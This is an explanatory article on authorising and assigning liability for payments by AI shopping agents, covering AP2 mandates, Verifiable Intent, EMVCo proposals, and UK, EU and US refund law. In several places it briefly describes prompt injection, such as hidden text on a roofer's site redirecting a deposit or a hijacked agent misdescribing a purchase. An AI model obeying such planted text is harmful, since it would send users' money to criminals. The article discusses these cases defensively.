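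Shikiar argues for acting early by pointing to magnetic-stripe cards, which the US payments industry replaced with chips only after fraud losses had topped $16 billion. His example also suggests that companies may not act until the losses have occurred.

Delegated logins can also reduce privacy. If every agent login goes through Google or Facebook, that company can see which services a person's agent visits. South and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest either giving each service a different pseudonym for the user or using verifiable credentials, which are signed statements that the agent can show to a service directly. However, verifiable credentials lack some of OpenID Connect's well-tested support for renewal and revocation.

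Broad scopes would undo much of the benefit. A user in a hurry will grant more access than the task needs, and a hijacked agent can then use all of that access. With narrow scopes, the agent has to ask for approval so often that people stop reading the requests. South describes a marketing analyst who tells an agent to move an advertising budget to wherever it gets the most clicks. That instruction could produce hundreds of actions in seconds, far too many to approve individually.

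South and colleagues propose letting the user write the limits in plain language, having an AI model translate them into formal rules, and asking the user to check the result. Ordinary software then enforces the rules. In their example, a user allows access to the directories for "projectAlpha" but not to financial folders, and the model writes a rule that blocks a folder called "financials2023". That rule might miss a folder called "Q3 forecasts", and a user skimming the rules might not notice. South and colleagues concede that reviewers can miss such errors and that prompt injection could corrupt the translation itself. Their most persuasive advice is to put the firm limits on resources, such as particular files or accounts, because software can check those exactly, which it can't do for a task like "Find me a good roofer".

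Chains of agents complicate responsibility. Suppose the woman's agent asks a second agent to check the roofers' company records. The second agent needs the roofers' names and nothing from her bank, but if the first agent passes on its own token, the second gets all the access that token allows. Token exchange prevents this by having the first agent ask the login server for a narrower token, which keeps control in one place but adds a delay each time. Formats such as Macaroons and Biscuits instead let the first agent add restrictions to a token without contacting the server, and the second agent cannot remove them. This is faster, but South calls revocation largely unsolved, because cancelling the first agent's access may not cancel tokens already passed down the chain.

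*OAuth Actor Receipts for Delegation Provenance* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a signed receipt for each step in a delegation chain, to show who did what. The receipts would help an investigator afterwards, but they would not stop a bad handover.

A delegated login also gives little protection against a persuasive caller. A man posing as a member of the bank's fraud team could tell a customer to connect a "security assistant" that he controls. She would sign in on the bank's real site, see the agent's name and approve it herself. The bank would still be in a somewhat better position than if he had talked her into making an ordinary payment, because the grant would have limits. Once the bank noticed the fraud, it could also look for the same agent on other customers' accounts and cut it off everywhere.

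Finally, a valid token doesn't show that the agent chose well. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent can produce a valid signature while acting outside its purpose or on details that differ from what a person approved. The paper was written by executives of ChainIT, which sells a system for checking authority before payments. It proposes a single-use credential for one exact transaction, much like the second token in the roofing example. This credential catches altered details but not a poor choice that stays within the rules.

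South and colleagues make the narrower claim that limits on resources contain the damage even when someone has tricked the agent. They also see a legal benefit. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, an agent's actions can bind a person who did not authorise them, if a third party reasonably believed that she had. A service that can check what she actually authorised has less need to rely on appearances. They acknowledge it is uncertain how courts will apply such doctrines to AI.

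The grant is less useful for settling a dispute when the agent stays within the grant's limits. If the woman had given the agent permission to send up to £5,000, a payment to a bad roofer would pass every check. To show that she had not asked for this, she would need a record of her instructions, but a login token contains only permissions.

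## The case for signed payment mandates

Unlike a login token, a payment mandate records what the user wants to buy and on what terms. It is signed, so the agent can show it at the checkout as proof of its instructions. Google, Mastercard and the FIDO Alliance, the idea's main supporters, argue that a user who has properly approved the instruction does not also need to approve the purchase.

Nishant Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, bases the argument on what people need to know when a purchase goes wrong: what the user authorised, what authority the agent had, and whether the purchase stayed within it. For an ordinary purchase, the click on "buy" establishes all three. An instruction from days earlier can also establish them if the user signed it, it sets limits, and the merchant and the bank can check the purchase against it themselves.

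The signature on a payment mandate shows that nobody has altered the instruction since the user approved it, and the mandate's limits cap the damage if the agent makes a mistake. The merchant and the bank have to check the mandate because a hijacked agent could ignore any limit that it alone enforced.

With a mandate, the user also sees the limits once, while setting up the task and presumably thinking about it, whereas live approval shows her the payee and amount of one payment, perhaps while she is doing something else. Supporters of live approval can reply that the limits may allow purchases she would have rejected if she had seen them.

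### The Agent Payments Protocol

Google published the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. In April 2026 it released version 0.2, which lets an agent pay while the user is away, and donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance. PaymentsJournal's *Google Donates Its Agentic Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* points out that the donation also helps Google keep its place in the field.

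AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* states that nobody can yet reliably prevent prompt injection. AP2 therefore treats every language model as a potential attacker, including the one inside the user's own shopping agent. Its core specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, divides a purchase among five roles.

| Role | What it does | May a language model run it? |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping agent | Finds products, fills the basket and makes the purchase | Yes, and AP2 expects it |
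| Merchant | Signs the basket, checks that the agent may buy those items and fulfils the order | Yes |
| Credential provider | Holds the user's payment details, checks that the agent may use them and releases a payment token | Yes |
| Merchant payment processor | Checks that the token belongs to this basket and takes the payment | Yes |
| Trusted surface | Shows the terms to the user, obtains consent and creates the signed mandate | No |

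Even where a language model may handle the conversation, deterministic code has to do the checking. One company can fill several or all of the roles. Card networks and the banks that issue cards sit behind the five roles and can also check payment mandates. AP2 leaves the choice of which agents a merchant admits to other methods, such as signed agent requests.

The trusted surface could be a wallet app, a phone's operating system, a browser, or a non-AI part of the agent's own app. The agent drafts the mandate, but the trusted surface displays it and asks for a fingerprint or similar check before signing, because a hijacked agent could describe the purchase falsely. One sample request in the documentation sends the text for the confirmation screen (an adult Holland Lop rabbit, $150) separately from the mandates, so a wallet that follows the sample must check that the text matches the mandates.

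### Two mandates for one basket

AP2 splits the user's approval into two documents. The checkout mandate covers the goods and goes to the merchant. The payment mandate covers the payee, the amount and the card, and goes to the credential provider, the card network and the merchant's payment processor. The split protects privacy, because the wallet company does not need to know what is in the basket and the merchant does not need to know the user's budget.

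Two separate documents could let an attacker combine the payment approval for one basket with the goods from another. AP2 prevents this with a hash. The merchant signs the finished basket, and the agent hashes the signed text, by default with SHA-256. Both mandates carry the resulting fingerprint:

`checkout_hash` (checkout mandate) = `transaction_id` (payment mandate) = SHA-256(signed basket)

If anyone changes an item or adds even a penny to the price, the fingerprint no longer matches. The credential provider can hold the fingerprint without learning what the user bought. A company holding it might still try to guess the purchase by hashing every likely basket and comparing the results. AP2 blocks this by requiring the merchant's signature to include fresh random data, so identical baskets produce different fingerprints.

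Either mandate can be open or closed. A closed mandate fixes one purchase. An open mandate sets limits and names the agent that may act within them. Checkout limits can cover acceptable items, quantities and merchants. Payment limits can cover the amount, payees, cards and dates, as well as a total budget for repeated purchases. AP2 makes all of these limits optional, so an open mandate is only as strict as the terms the user signs. Developers can define new kinds of limit, and software that does not recognise one must treat it as failed.

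### With the user present

AP2's *Flow Examples* describes both kinds of purchase step by step. When the user is present, a purchase runs like this:

1. The shopping agent fills a basket, and the merchant signs it.
2. The agent chooses a card from those the credential provider offers, drafts both closed mandates and passes them to the trusted surface.
3. The trusted surface displays the terms, authenticates the user and signs both mandates with the user's key.
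4. The agent sends the payment mandate to the credential provider, which verifies it and returns a payment token.
5. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandate to the merchant, which compares the mandate with the current basket and starts the payment.
6. The payment processor checks the token against the basket's fingerprint and takes the payment. The processor and the merchant each issue a signed receipt.

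This resembles ChatGPT Wallet, except that the merchant and the payment companies can verify the approval themselves, while the Wallet's approval is a record that OpenAI keeps. The user's signature covers an exact amount and a named payee, so this flow also comes close to what dynamic linking requires. Any party can still ask for another check, such as the confirmation that banks already request for some online card payments. AP2 concedes that when the user approves the exact basket, an ordinary web checkout would often work just as well.

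### With the user away

In the human-not-present flow, the user gives approval before the basket exists. The agent restates the task as it understands it, and the user confirms with a fingerprint or similar check. The trusted surface then signs two open mandates, each containing the limits and the agent's public key, and the user can leave.

When the agent finds something suitable, it writes the closed mandates and signs them with its own private key. It presents each closed mandate together with the open one behind it. The company checking them verifies that the agent's key signed the purchase, that the user's signature authorizes that key, and that the purchase fits the limits the user signed. As with the login token in the roofing example, a stolen open mandate is useless without the agent's private key. The documentation suggests putting ordinary code between the language model and that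 key to inspect each purchase before it is signed.

### Two concert tickets, £300, until midnight

Suppose a man wants two tickets for a concert. They go on sale at noon on Friday 11 December 2026, when he will be at work. At 9 a.m. he tells his agent to buy two seats in the stalls for at most £300 in total and to give up at midnight. The agent drafts two open mandates, his wallet app displays them, and he approves with a fingerprint. The main contents are these:

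| Mandate | Field | Value | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkout | `checkout.line_items` | 2 × `stalls-seat` | Fixes the goods and the quantity |
| Checkout | `checkout.allowed_merchants` | The venue's box office | Excludes resellers |
| Payment | `payment.amount_range` | GBP, maximum `30000` | Caps the total at £300, in pence |
| Payment | `payment.allowed_payees` | The venue's box office | Keeps the money from going elsewhere |
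| Payment | `payment.reference` | Hash of the open checkout mandate | Reserves the money for this task |
| Both | `cnf` | The agent's public key | Stops anyone else from using the mandate |
| Both | `exp` | `1797033600` | Ends both mandates at midnight |

AP2 defines the cap as a whole number of the currency's smallest unit, but one example in its documentation gives a maximum of 100.50. A developer who copied that pattern and entered 300 to mean £300 would limit the man to £3.

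At noon the agent puts two stalls seats at £145 each in a basket, and the box office signs it. The agent computes the fingerprint, then completes and signs both closed mandates. It sends the open and closed payment mandates to the wallet company, which is the credential provider here. The wallet company verifies the man's and the agent's signatures and checks that midnight has not passed, that the box office is on the list of payees and that the £290 total is within the £300 limit. It then releases a payment token.

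The agent takes the token and the checkout mandates to the box office, which confirms that the fingerprint belongs to the basket it signed and that the basket holds exactly two acceptable seats. The box office does not enforce the £300 cap, which appears only in the payment mandate. This benefits the man, because a seller that knew his limit in advance could raise its price to match. The payment processor then charges the card, and the agent collects the receipts.

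Suppose the box office adds a £20 booking fee, bringing the total to £310. The wallet company checks this against the mandate's £300 limit and refuses the payment. It returns a signed receipt with the error `invalid_mandate` and releases no token, so the agent cannot pay. A competent agent would have noticed the problem first, but the check also stops an agent that gets the sum wrong or one that a criminal has hijacked.

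The refusal is final for that basket. Because the agent now holds a rejection receipt, it can try another basket until midnight. The man can also buy the £310 tickets by approving them himself, as a new purchase with the user present. The agent cannot drop the mandates and pay in the usual way. The *AP2 Mandates Extension* to the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a common format for checkouts, requires the shop to reject any order that lacks a mandate in a session where the shop and the agent's platform have agreed to use AP2.

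The price cap would miss some errors that the item limit catches. Two seats and a £10 souvenir programme come to exactly £300, so the wallet company would release a token. The box office should still reject the order, because the programme is not on the list of items. A seller has a reason to allow the extra sale, but the signed basket would show the programme if the man complained.

Suppose he had also asked for seats side by side. AP2 has no standard limit for that, so the agent's software adds one that the box office's system does not recognise. The box office returns a different error, `unresolved_constraint`, because it cannot tell whether the basket meets that limit. The agent can then ask the man to decide. His wallet shows him the seats and the £290 total, he approves with a fingerprint, and the purchase continues as if he had been there from the start. If he is in a meeting until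 two, the seats may be sold before he can approve.

Merchants can also bring the user back when they are unsure whether they can meet the request, for example because it names no specific product. That would probably happen often. In AP2's example of a purchase made in the user's absence, the user asks for two concert tickets "close to the main stage" for no more than $1,000. Version 0.2 has no way to set a limit on distance from a stage, so the user would need to approve a list of acceptable ticket types.

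The woman with the leaking roof would fare worse because she could not list the roofer in advance, and a roofing quote has no product code. Without those limits, her mandate would be little more than a £5,000 cap on a payment to anyone. AP2's initial design also concentrates on cards and similar methods, in which the merchant collects the money. Support for bank transfers, which many people would use to pay a roofer, is planned.

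If the man changes his mind at 10 a.m., he depends mainly on the agent's software to discard the mandates. AP2 recommends that agents give users a way to manage active mandates, but it does not cover managing them through a separate wallet. For this reason, it recommends the shortest expiry time that the task permits. The sample mandates in the documentation last one hour.

### Receipts for disputes

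The merchant's receipt covers the order, and the processor's receipt covers the payment. Each contains a hash of the closed mandate it was issued for, so a receipt for one purchase cannot pass as a receipt for another. Failed attempts also produce receipts, with an error code instead of an order number.

If the box office sent the man balcony tickets, his bank or card network could recompute the fingerprint of the signed basket, check it against both mandates and check that both receipts refer to those mandates. The basket would list two stalls seats, so the box office would be at fault. If he had instead approved a mandate with the wrong night's ticket code, the same evidence could count against him, because it would show that the agent bought exactly what he had signed for.

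Gathering the file may be awkward because the wallet company has the payment mandate but only a fingerprint of the basket. The box office and the company behind the agent have the basket, and either may prefer not to help. AP2 has no automatic way to request the basket, though the fingerprint could serve as a reference number. AP2 also does not specify how long anyone must keep the documents.

### Who holds the signing key

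AP2 permits two signing arrangements, so "signed by the user" is not always literally true. In the user-credential model, a bank or other trusted issuer gives the user a digital credential with its own key, usually in a wallet, and the user's approval triggers a signature from that key. Merchants need to trust only the issuer, and the user can give mandates to any number of agents.

In the trusted-agent-provider model, the user holds no key. The company behind the agent displays the terms in its own app, obtains consent and signs the mandate with a company key. The open mandates in AP2's documentation follow this model, since their key is labeled "agent-provider-key-1". As a result, in UCP's words, the business "trusts the platform's signature implies user consent".

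This weakens the proof considerably. The signature shows that the company vouched for the man's consent, which the company cannot later deny, but it does not show that he touched his phone. If he says he never saw the terms, the merchant cannot settle the question by verifying the signature. Someone would have to examine the logs of the company, which may also have built the agent whose mistake caused the dispute.

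A leaked company key would also do more harm than a leaked user key, because a thief could use it to forge the consent of all the company's customers instead of one. AP2 requires the company to keep the agent away from the key and to sign only through the trusted surface, but a merchant cannot see whether the company complies. The company may also be the credential provider, in which case it would write the agent, show the terms, sign for the user and check the limits, leaving the card network and the merchant's side as the only independent checks.

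The arrangement has practical advantages. Users need no new credential, and shops already rely on a few large technology companies for payments. The credentials that users would hold themselves are also new. AP2's sample request uses the EMV Digital Payment Credential, and EMVCo, which manages the technical specifications for chip cards, had a draft of that credential's schema open for public review until 23 July 2026. A company-held key is a reasonable way to start, but calling the result proof of the user's intent overstates it.

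### Verifiable Intent

Mastercard's proposal, Verifiable Intent, ties evidence of the user's intent to a key on their own device. Mastercard developed it with Google and released it in March 2026. Fourez (2026), Mastercard's chief digital officer, argues in *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* that when people delegate purchases, their intent becomes harder to see at the moment of payment and more important to verify.

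Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026) builds the evidence in layers:

1. A credential provider signs a credential linking the user's card to a key on the user's device. It lasts about a year.
2. The device key signs the user's approval. If the user is present, the approval covers the final purchase and lasts about 15 minutes. If not, it contains limits and the agent's public key, and lasts between 24 hours and 30 days.
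3. If the user is away, the agent's key signs two statements, one about the payment for the card network and one about the basket for the merchant. They share a hash and last about five minutes.

For the concert tickets, the card network could trace the signatures from the noon purchase back to the man's device, then to the company that vouched for his device key, so it would not need to take the agent company's word that he had consented. But the shortest lifetime listed for an absent user's approval is 24 hours, longer than the 15 hours he wanted to give his agent.

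AP2's mandates are already signed evidence, so AP2 and Verifiable Intent overlap more than Kaushik suggests in describing AP2 as the layer that coordinates consent and Verifiable Intent as the layer that proves it. In practice, Verifiable Intent mainly adds a requirement for the user's device key, which is optional in AP2.

Verifiable Intent makes only some instructions enforceable. Software can check the amount, payee and merchant, but a product's name, brand, colour and size are only informational. If a user asks for size 9 shoes and the agent buys size 10, the description might help the user in a dispute, but the payment could still go through. The specification also excludes dispute resolution and does not claim to comply with payment laws such as PSD2.

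It was still a draft, version 0.1, in April 2026. Fourez had announced in March that Mastercard would build it into Agent Pay, its service for purchases by AI agents, within months, and payment firms including Adyen, Fiserv and Worldpay endorsed it. Consumers are more hesitant. According to Mastercard, one in ten people would let an agent complete a purchase autonomously. A survey by the payments news site PYMNTS found that 37% would let agents authorise payments, while 56% would let them search and compare products (*EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments*, 2026). The 10% and 37% figures may differ because of the wording, since letting an agent authorise a payment need not mean letting it complete the purchase alone.

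### EMVCo's shared record of intent

A signed mandate works best for a single purchase, because all the evidence fits in one file. Repeated purchases are harder. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* gives the example of a consumer who lets an agent spend up to $300 a month on groceries. The first purchase, for $70, is within the limit, and the next two may be too. A fourth could push the total over the limit, even though the card is valid and the shop has done nothing wrong.

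AP2 has a budget limit, but whoever enforces it must keep a running total of payments. That is easy if one wallet company handles them all. If the mandate covers cards from two providers, each may see only the payments made through it, and the agent could spend nearly the full budget through each.

EMVCo, which belongs to American Express, Discover, JCB, Mastercard, UnionPay and Visa, proposes a shared service to close this gap. On 1 September 2026, it published a draft framework for "Intent Services" (EMVCo, 2026). Before, during and after a transaction, payment companies could use these services to register, look up and update what the consumer has authorised. EMVCo says the services would complement signed evidence such as Verifiable Intent. It may also develop ways to identify the agent behind a payment and to mark a transaction as an agent's.

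A shared register of intentions would probably weaken some of AP2's privacy protection. AP2 shows each company only the part of an instruction that it needs, while the register would hold many people's shopping plans in one service. EMVCo intends to limit retrieval to authorised participants, so the effect on privacy would depend largely on who qualifies and how much they can see. The service would also need to be available when the agent pays, whereas a merchant can check a signature without contacting anyone.

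Intent Services are still a proposal. The draft is a basis for possible specifications, and its public comment period closed on 30 September. According to Subscription Insider's *AI Agents Raise a New Question*, the draft imposes no new requirements on merchants that sell subscriptions.

### FIDO's payments group

The FIDO Alliance is trying to turn AP2 and Verifiable Intent into common standards. It announced in April 2026 that its Payments Technical Working Group, chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa, would do the work. The two companies' cooperation matters because a shop would gain little from a mandate that only one card network accepted. AP2's developers also expect the Alliance's separate group on agent authentication to handle part of their specification.

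Both documents are starting points that the group will review and change, and neither was a FIDO standard when the group took them on. Companies that build on AP2 0.2 or Verifiable Intent 0.1 therefore accept that the formats may change. AP2 partly allows for this by putting a version number in every mandate, which the software checking it must match exactly.

A FIDO standard could set the format of the evidence without deciding who pays. AP2's stated aim is to help card networks set their own liability rules. If the man's agent buys exactly what his mandate permits and he still wants his money back, the signatures can show what he approved, but the networks, banks and lawmakers have to decide whether he bears the loss.

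## The case for deciding in advance who bears the loss

No fingerprint, login token or signed mandate can show that a person understood a payment or chose it freely. Supporters of liability rules conclude that lawmakers should stop looking for perfect proof of consent and decide in advance who bears the loss when a payment goes wrong. They usually favor placing it on whoever could have prevented it most cheaply, an idea the legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed in his work on accident law.

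Suppose one kind of scam costs a bank's customers £10 million a year. The bank could halve that loss by holding first payments to new accounts for a few hours, at a cost of £1 million. Customers could also halve it by hanging up on every caller and ringing the bank back, but the time they spent would be worth far more than £5 million. The bank has little financial reason to add the delay if customers bear the loss, but if the bank bears it, adding the delay leaves the bank £4 million better off.

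The incentive works only if the bank knows beforehand that it will pay. Shlomit Wagman, who argues that agents should not need approval for every purchase, adds that a firm can price and insure a risk once the rules assign it to someone. She expects that without such rules, nearly every failure by an agent will become a dispute.

### The chip card model

Wagman takes as a model a change that the US card networks made in October 2015. Until then, the bank that issued a card usually paid when a criminal used a counterfeit copy in a shop. After the change, the side that had not adopted chip technology paid. If the bank had issued a chip card and the shop still read the magnetic stripe, the loss fell on the shop's side. If both had upgraded, or neither had, the bank paid as before. No law forced shops to buy new terminals, but those that kept the old ones took on a new cost.

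The facts in a chip dispute were easy to establish, because the transaction record showed whether the terminal had read the chip. The networks' contracts already bound both sides, and chips reliably stopped criminals from making usable copies. A scam call is harder to fit into this model because the victim's bank has no contract with the phone company that carried the call, and no equipment reliably stops one person from persuading another.

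Fraud also shifts when security improves. Chip cards did not protect online purchases, so criminals turned to those. Signifyd, which sells fraud prevention to shops, describes a similar shift towards account takeover and fraudulent returns after strong customer authentication (SCA) made payments harder to fake. A rule that covers one kind of fraud therefore needs regular revision.

### The coached victim in the UK

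Before October 2024, UK law left most of the loss with the victim unless her bank chose to refund her. Philipp v Barclays (2023) shows why. Mrs Philipp relied on the Quincecare duty, which requires a bank to hold back a payment if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the person giving the instruction is defrauding the customer.

Mrs Philipp went to a Barclays branch even though a police officer had visited the couple at home and warned them about the fraud, according to Wedlake Bell's *Quincecare Duty Redefined* (2023). This did not help her case, but the Supreme Court decided it on principle. Maitland Chambers' *The Supreme Court hand down a landmark judgment* explains that Lord Leggatt held the Quincecare duty to be an application of ordinary agency law. A finance director may give instructions for his company but has no authority to steal from it, so a bank with good reason to suspect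 him must check. Mrs Philipp gave the instructions herself, and her authority over her own money was not in doubt.

The Court let her pursue one other claim, that Barclays had been too slow to try to recall the payments, according to the law firm Travers Smith. It left it to regulators and Parliament to decide whether banks should refund deceived customers.

By then Parliament had already told the Payment Systems Regulator to require refunds. The resulting rule took effect on 7 October 2024. It replaced a voluntary code and introduced shared liability between the sending and receiving firms, as the legal news site Regulation Tomorrow (2026) notes. Its main terms are these:

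| Term | What the rule provides |
|---|---|
| Who can claim | Individuals, very small businesses and small charities |
| Payments covered | Transfers between UK accounts through Faster Payments or CHAPS, the two main systems for sending money between banks |
| Cap | £85,000 per claim |
| Excess | Up to £100, which the bank may deduct if it wishes |
| Deadlines | The customer has 13 months to claim. The bank has five business days to pay, or up to 35 if it needs more information |
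| Split | The sending bank refunds the customer and recovers half from the receiving bank |
| Main exceptions | Fraud by the customer, and gross negligence |

A bank can refuse a claim if it proves that the customer was grossly negligent, which here means showing a very serious lack of care in ignoring a warning from the bank or the police, reporting late, withholding information the bank reasonably requested, or refusing to involve the police. Neither this exception nor the excess applies to a customer whose vulnerability left her less able to protect herself from the scam.

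Under these terms, the woman who sent £4,800 to a "safe account" would receive at least £4,700. If her bank deducted the full excess, it would recover £2,350 from the bank that held the fraudster's account. Mrs Philipp would still lose almost everything, because her money went abroad and the rule doesn't cover such payments. Even if the accounts had been in Britain, the police warning might have defeated her claim, and at best she would have recovered £85,000 of her £700,000 for each claim she could make. The regulator first set the cap at £415,000 but lowered it a few weeks before the rule began.

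The rule also excludes card payments, cash, transfers to an account the customer controls, and civil disputes, such as a disagreement with a legitimate builder over bad work. Criminals can exploit the exclusion for a customer's own accounts by getting a victim to move money to a cryptocurrency account in her own name, then stealing it from there.

Under the equal split, if a measure costs the sending bank £3 million and prevents £5 million of losses, that bank saves only £2.5 million and has no financial reason to adopt it. But the split also gives the receiving bank, which previously had little at stake, a reason to find the accounts through which criminals collect money. Of the two banks, only the receiving bank can see those accounts.

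An independent evaluation found that losses fell in the rule's first year. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) is now adjusting the terms. It plans to consult in December 2026 on matters including claims that banks cannot resolve within 35 business days, and to consider clearer guidance on the standard of caution, civil disputes and transfers between a customer's own accounts. It expects to publish its decision in May 2027.

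### The EU's new regulation

The EU is replacing much of PSD2 with a payments regulation that is not yet in force. The Council, which represents the member states, adopted its position on 29 October 2026 by 27 votes to 0 (Berryman, *Two EU sites, two clocks*, 2026). A European Parliament committee backed the text on 1 December, and the final vote is due on 14 December (The Portugal Brief, *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back*, 2026). Most of the rules will apply 21 months after the regulation enters into force, which would be around the end of 2028 if the EU publishes it early in 2027. Until then PSD2 guarantees refunds mainly for unauthorised payments.

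The agreed text in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) departs from that approach. In its recitals, the legislators acknowledge that a customer may authorise a payment "on manipulated premises affecting the integrity of the consent", and conclude that refunds can no longer be limited to unauthorised payments. They also reject refunds for every fraud, because the cost to banks would be disproportionate and customers might become less careful (moral hazard).

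Article 59 is the compromise. It covers a consumer whom a fraudster deceived by posing as her bank through one of the bank's own channels, such as its phone number, email address or website, or through a convincing copy of its website or app. If she promptly tells the bank and the police, the bank has 15 business days to refund the full amount, with no cap, or justify a refusal. It can refuse only if it proves that she acted fraudulently or with gross negligence.

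The UK rule covers more kinds of deception than the EU's Article 59, but Article 59 covers larger sums. If the man who phoned about the safe account had made the bank's number appear on the woman's screen, Article 59 would give her the full £4,800, and it would also cover a loss of £700,000. If he had called from an ordinary mobile and only said he was from the bank, her claim under Article 59 would be doubtful. If he had posed as a police officer, Article 59 would give her nothing, while the UK rule would treat all three calls alike.

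Article 83 could help some of the victims whom Article 59 leaves out. The sender's bank must screen a payment for signs of fraud before executing it, and the recipient's bank must do the same before releasing the money. If the sender's bank cannot show her that both banks did so, it must refund her unless she acted fraudulently. This is the part of the regulation closest to the chip card rule, because who bears the loss depends on whether a firm used a particular safeguard. But the bank has to prove only that the screening took place, so poor screening might be enough.

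### The US test and two other models

In the United States, Regulation E governs electronic transfers from consumers' bank accounts, including debit card payments. A transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer started it without actual authority and the consumer received no benefit. If she reports an unauthorised transfer within two business days of learning that her card or login was lost or stolen, she loses at most $50. Longer delays raise her share of the loss.

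The woman on the phone started the transfer herself, so it fails the first part of the test and Regulation E gives her no refund. If the caller had told the same story and taken the same amount, but had made the transfer himself using a one-time code she read to him, the official commentary would treat it as unauthorised, because he obtained the means of access by fraud.

Because of this distinction, stronger authentication should reduce fraud but probably also moves some of the remaining losses from the bank to the customer. If she uses a passkey, the caller can only succeed by persuading her to make the transfer herself. Zelle, a payment network owned by large US banks, reduces this effect by requiring its members to refund some victims of impostors, but that is a network rule rather than a legal right.

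Singapore and Australia put more weight on whether firms met their duties. Under Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework, in force since December 2024, a bank pays if it failed to meet set duties such as sending real-time alerts. If the bank met its duties but the phone company failed to filter scam messages, the phone company pays. If both complied, the customer bears the loss. The framework covers phishing, in which a victim gives up her login details on a fake site, and excludes payments that victims make themselves. Australia's Scams Prevention Framework, passed in February 2025, provides for duties on banks, phone companies and digital platforms, with large fines for breaches. It does not guarantee refunds, and a victim generally needs to show that a firm broke its obligations.

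### When an agent exceeds its instructions

These rules were written with human fraudsters and customers in mind, and they fit agents badly. When a criminal hijacks an agent, there is a fraud for the law to act on, but when an agent misunderstands its user, there may be no wrongdoer.

The EU regulation deals fairly well with hijacking. Article 49 treats a payment as unauthorised if a third party started or modified it without the customer's consent. Hidden text on a roofer's website that redirects the deposit to a criminal's account seems to fit that wording. The customer's bank would then owe her a refund unless it could prove she had been grossly negligent. That would be easier to prove if she had pasted her banking password into a chat window than if she had connected the agent through the bank's own delegated login.

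The UK reimbursement rule fits less well, because it covers cases where a criminal deceives the customer, and here the criminal deceived her software. She would probably have to argue that the payment was unauthorised. If the agent had misread her request and paid a genuine roofer, but the wrong one, she would have no fraud claim under UK or EU rules.

Philipp might help her if a court treated an AI agent like a human one. Gliddon, Ritchie and Davies (2023), in *Case Law Update*, summarise the judgment as confining the Quincecare duty to cases in which an agent acts for the customer. Under that duty, a bank with strong grounds to think that the AI agent was working against its user would have to stop and check. A court is unlikely to take this view, since English law does not recognise software as a legal agent, and it could easily treat the order as the customer's own.

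US law is clearer and mostly worse for the customer. *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, by the US law firm Goodwin, considers the law on disputes between customers and their banks largely settled. A customer who gives an agent her bank credentials is responsible for its transfers, even those beyond her instructions, until she tells the bank that the agent is no longer authorized. The commentary on Regulation E applies the same principle to a relative or colleague who borrows a card and spends more than the customer allowed. Software is not a "person" in this sense, and PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) points out that it cannot bear responsibility under existing US law. This probably doesn't help the customer, because a court could treat the agent as her tool and the transfer as her own.

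Businesses have even less protection. Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which also governs wire transfers, lets a bank and its customer agree on a security procedure. If the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank follows it in good faith, the customer generally has to cover even unauthorised payments. A company whose bookkeeping agent had access to that procedure could lose the whole amount of such a payment.

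### Credit cards and debit cards

A US shopper has better grounds for a dispute if her agent pays by credit card rather than debit card. Regulation Z, which covers credit cards, also treats a payment as authorised if the person making it had actual, implied or apparent authority, and Goodwin thinks this arguably includes an agent that went beyond its instructions. But it lets the cardholder dispute a charge for goods or services that she did not accept or that the seller did not deliver as agreed. Regulation E has no equivalent for debit cards, so a debit cardholder with the same complaint depends on the card network's rules or the bank's goodwill.

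Suppose an agent orders a brown office chair when its user asked for black. The seller delivers what the agent ordered, so "not as agreed" is a weak argument. The user might still refuse the chair and claim that she never accepted it. If the card issuer sides with her, it credits her account and in practice the merchant bears the loss, although the agent made the mistake. Goodwin warns that shoppers who merely dislike an agent's choice have a reason to make similar claims. Payment processors can also penalize merchants with many disputes or stop serving them.

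Large merchants can use contracts to pass this risk on to the company behind the agent, but small ones seldom have the bargaining power. Signifyd complains on merchants' behalf that, when an agent makes the purchase, they may not see the device and behaviour data that normally help them spot fraud. If losses should fall on whoever can prevent them most cheaply, the merchant is often the wrong party to pay.

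Bramwell describes consumers' legal protections as "murky" in *Can You Get Your Money Back* (2026). US law is least settled on disputes between the user and the company that provides the agent. Goodwin gives the example of an agent that books a connecting flight matching every stated preference but leaving one hour to clear customs and recheck the bags. The user can argue that a usable ticket was an obvious condition, and the provider can reply that she never stated it. Courts would have to decide such cases one by one, based on what she told the agent, how it interpreted her instructions and what records survive.

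### Who should pay

The proposals for settling these disputes in advance name different parties, and each has a serious argument behind it.

| Who pays | Argument for | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Banks | They can delay payments, see patterns across many customers and spread the cost | They see the payment but not the scam call or the agent's instructions |
| Platforms and phone companies | Many scams start with their adverts, messages and calls | It is hard to prove which advert or call caused a loss |
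| AI providers | They alone can fix the model, and they hold much of the record | Users give vague instructions, and providers cannot reliably prevent prompt injection |
| Users | They choose the agent, set its limits and benefit from it | They cannot inspect or repair it |

Banks pay under the UK rule and will pay for some scams under the EU regulation. UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, argues that technology and phone companies should share the cost, because most of these scams begin on their services. The European Parliament won a version of this. In its *Payment services deal*, René Repasi, who led Parliament's negotiations on the regulation, called the deal a win because it established liability for "online platforms where fraud started".

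Finextra reports that CCIA Europe, which represents technology companies, called the approach to fraud liability "dangerous and misguided" and complained that the deal favoured big banks and telecoms companies. The complaint about telecoms has some basis, because the regulation requires phone companies to act against impersonation, but the new duty to compensate banks applies to hosting services, such as social networks.

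That duty is also limited. As the law firm William Fry explains, a platform becomes liable only if it fails to remove fraudulent content that someone has reported to it. The bank therefore bears the first victims' losses. The platform also reimburses the bank only for refunds of unauthorised payments and bank impersonation fraud. If a fake investment advert persuades someone to send money, Article 59 usually gives them no refund, so the bank has nothing to reclaim under this provision.

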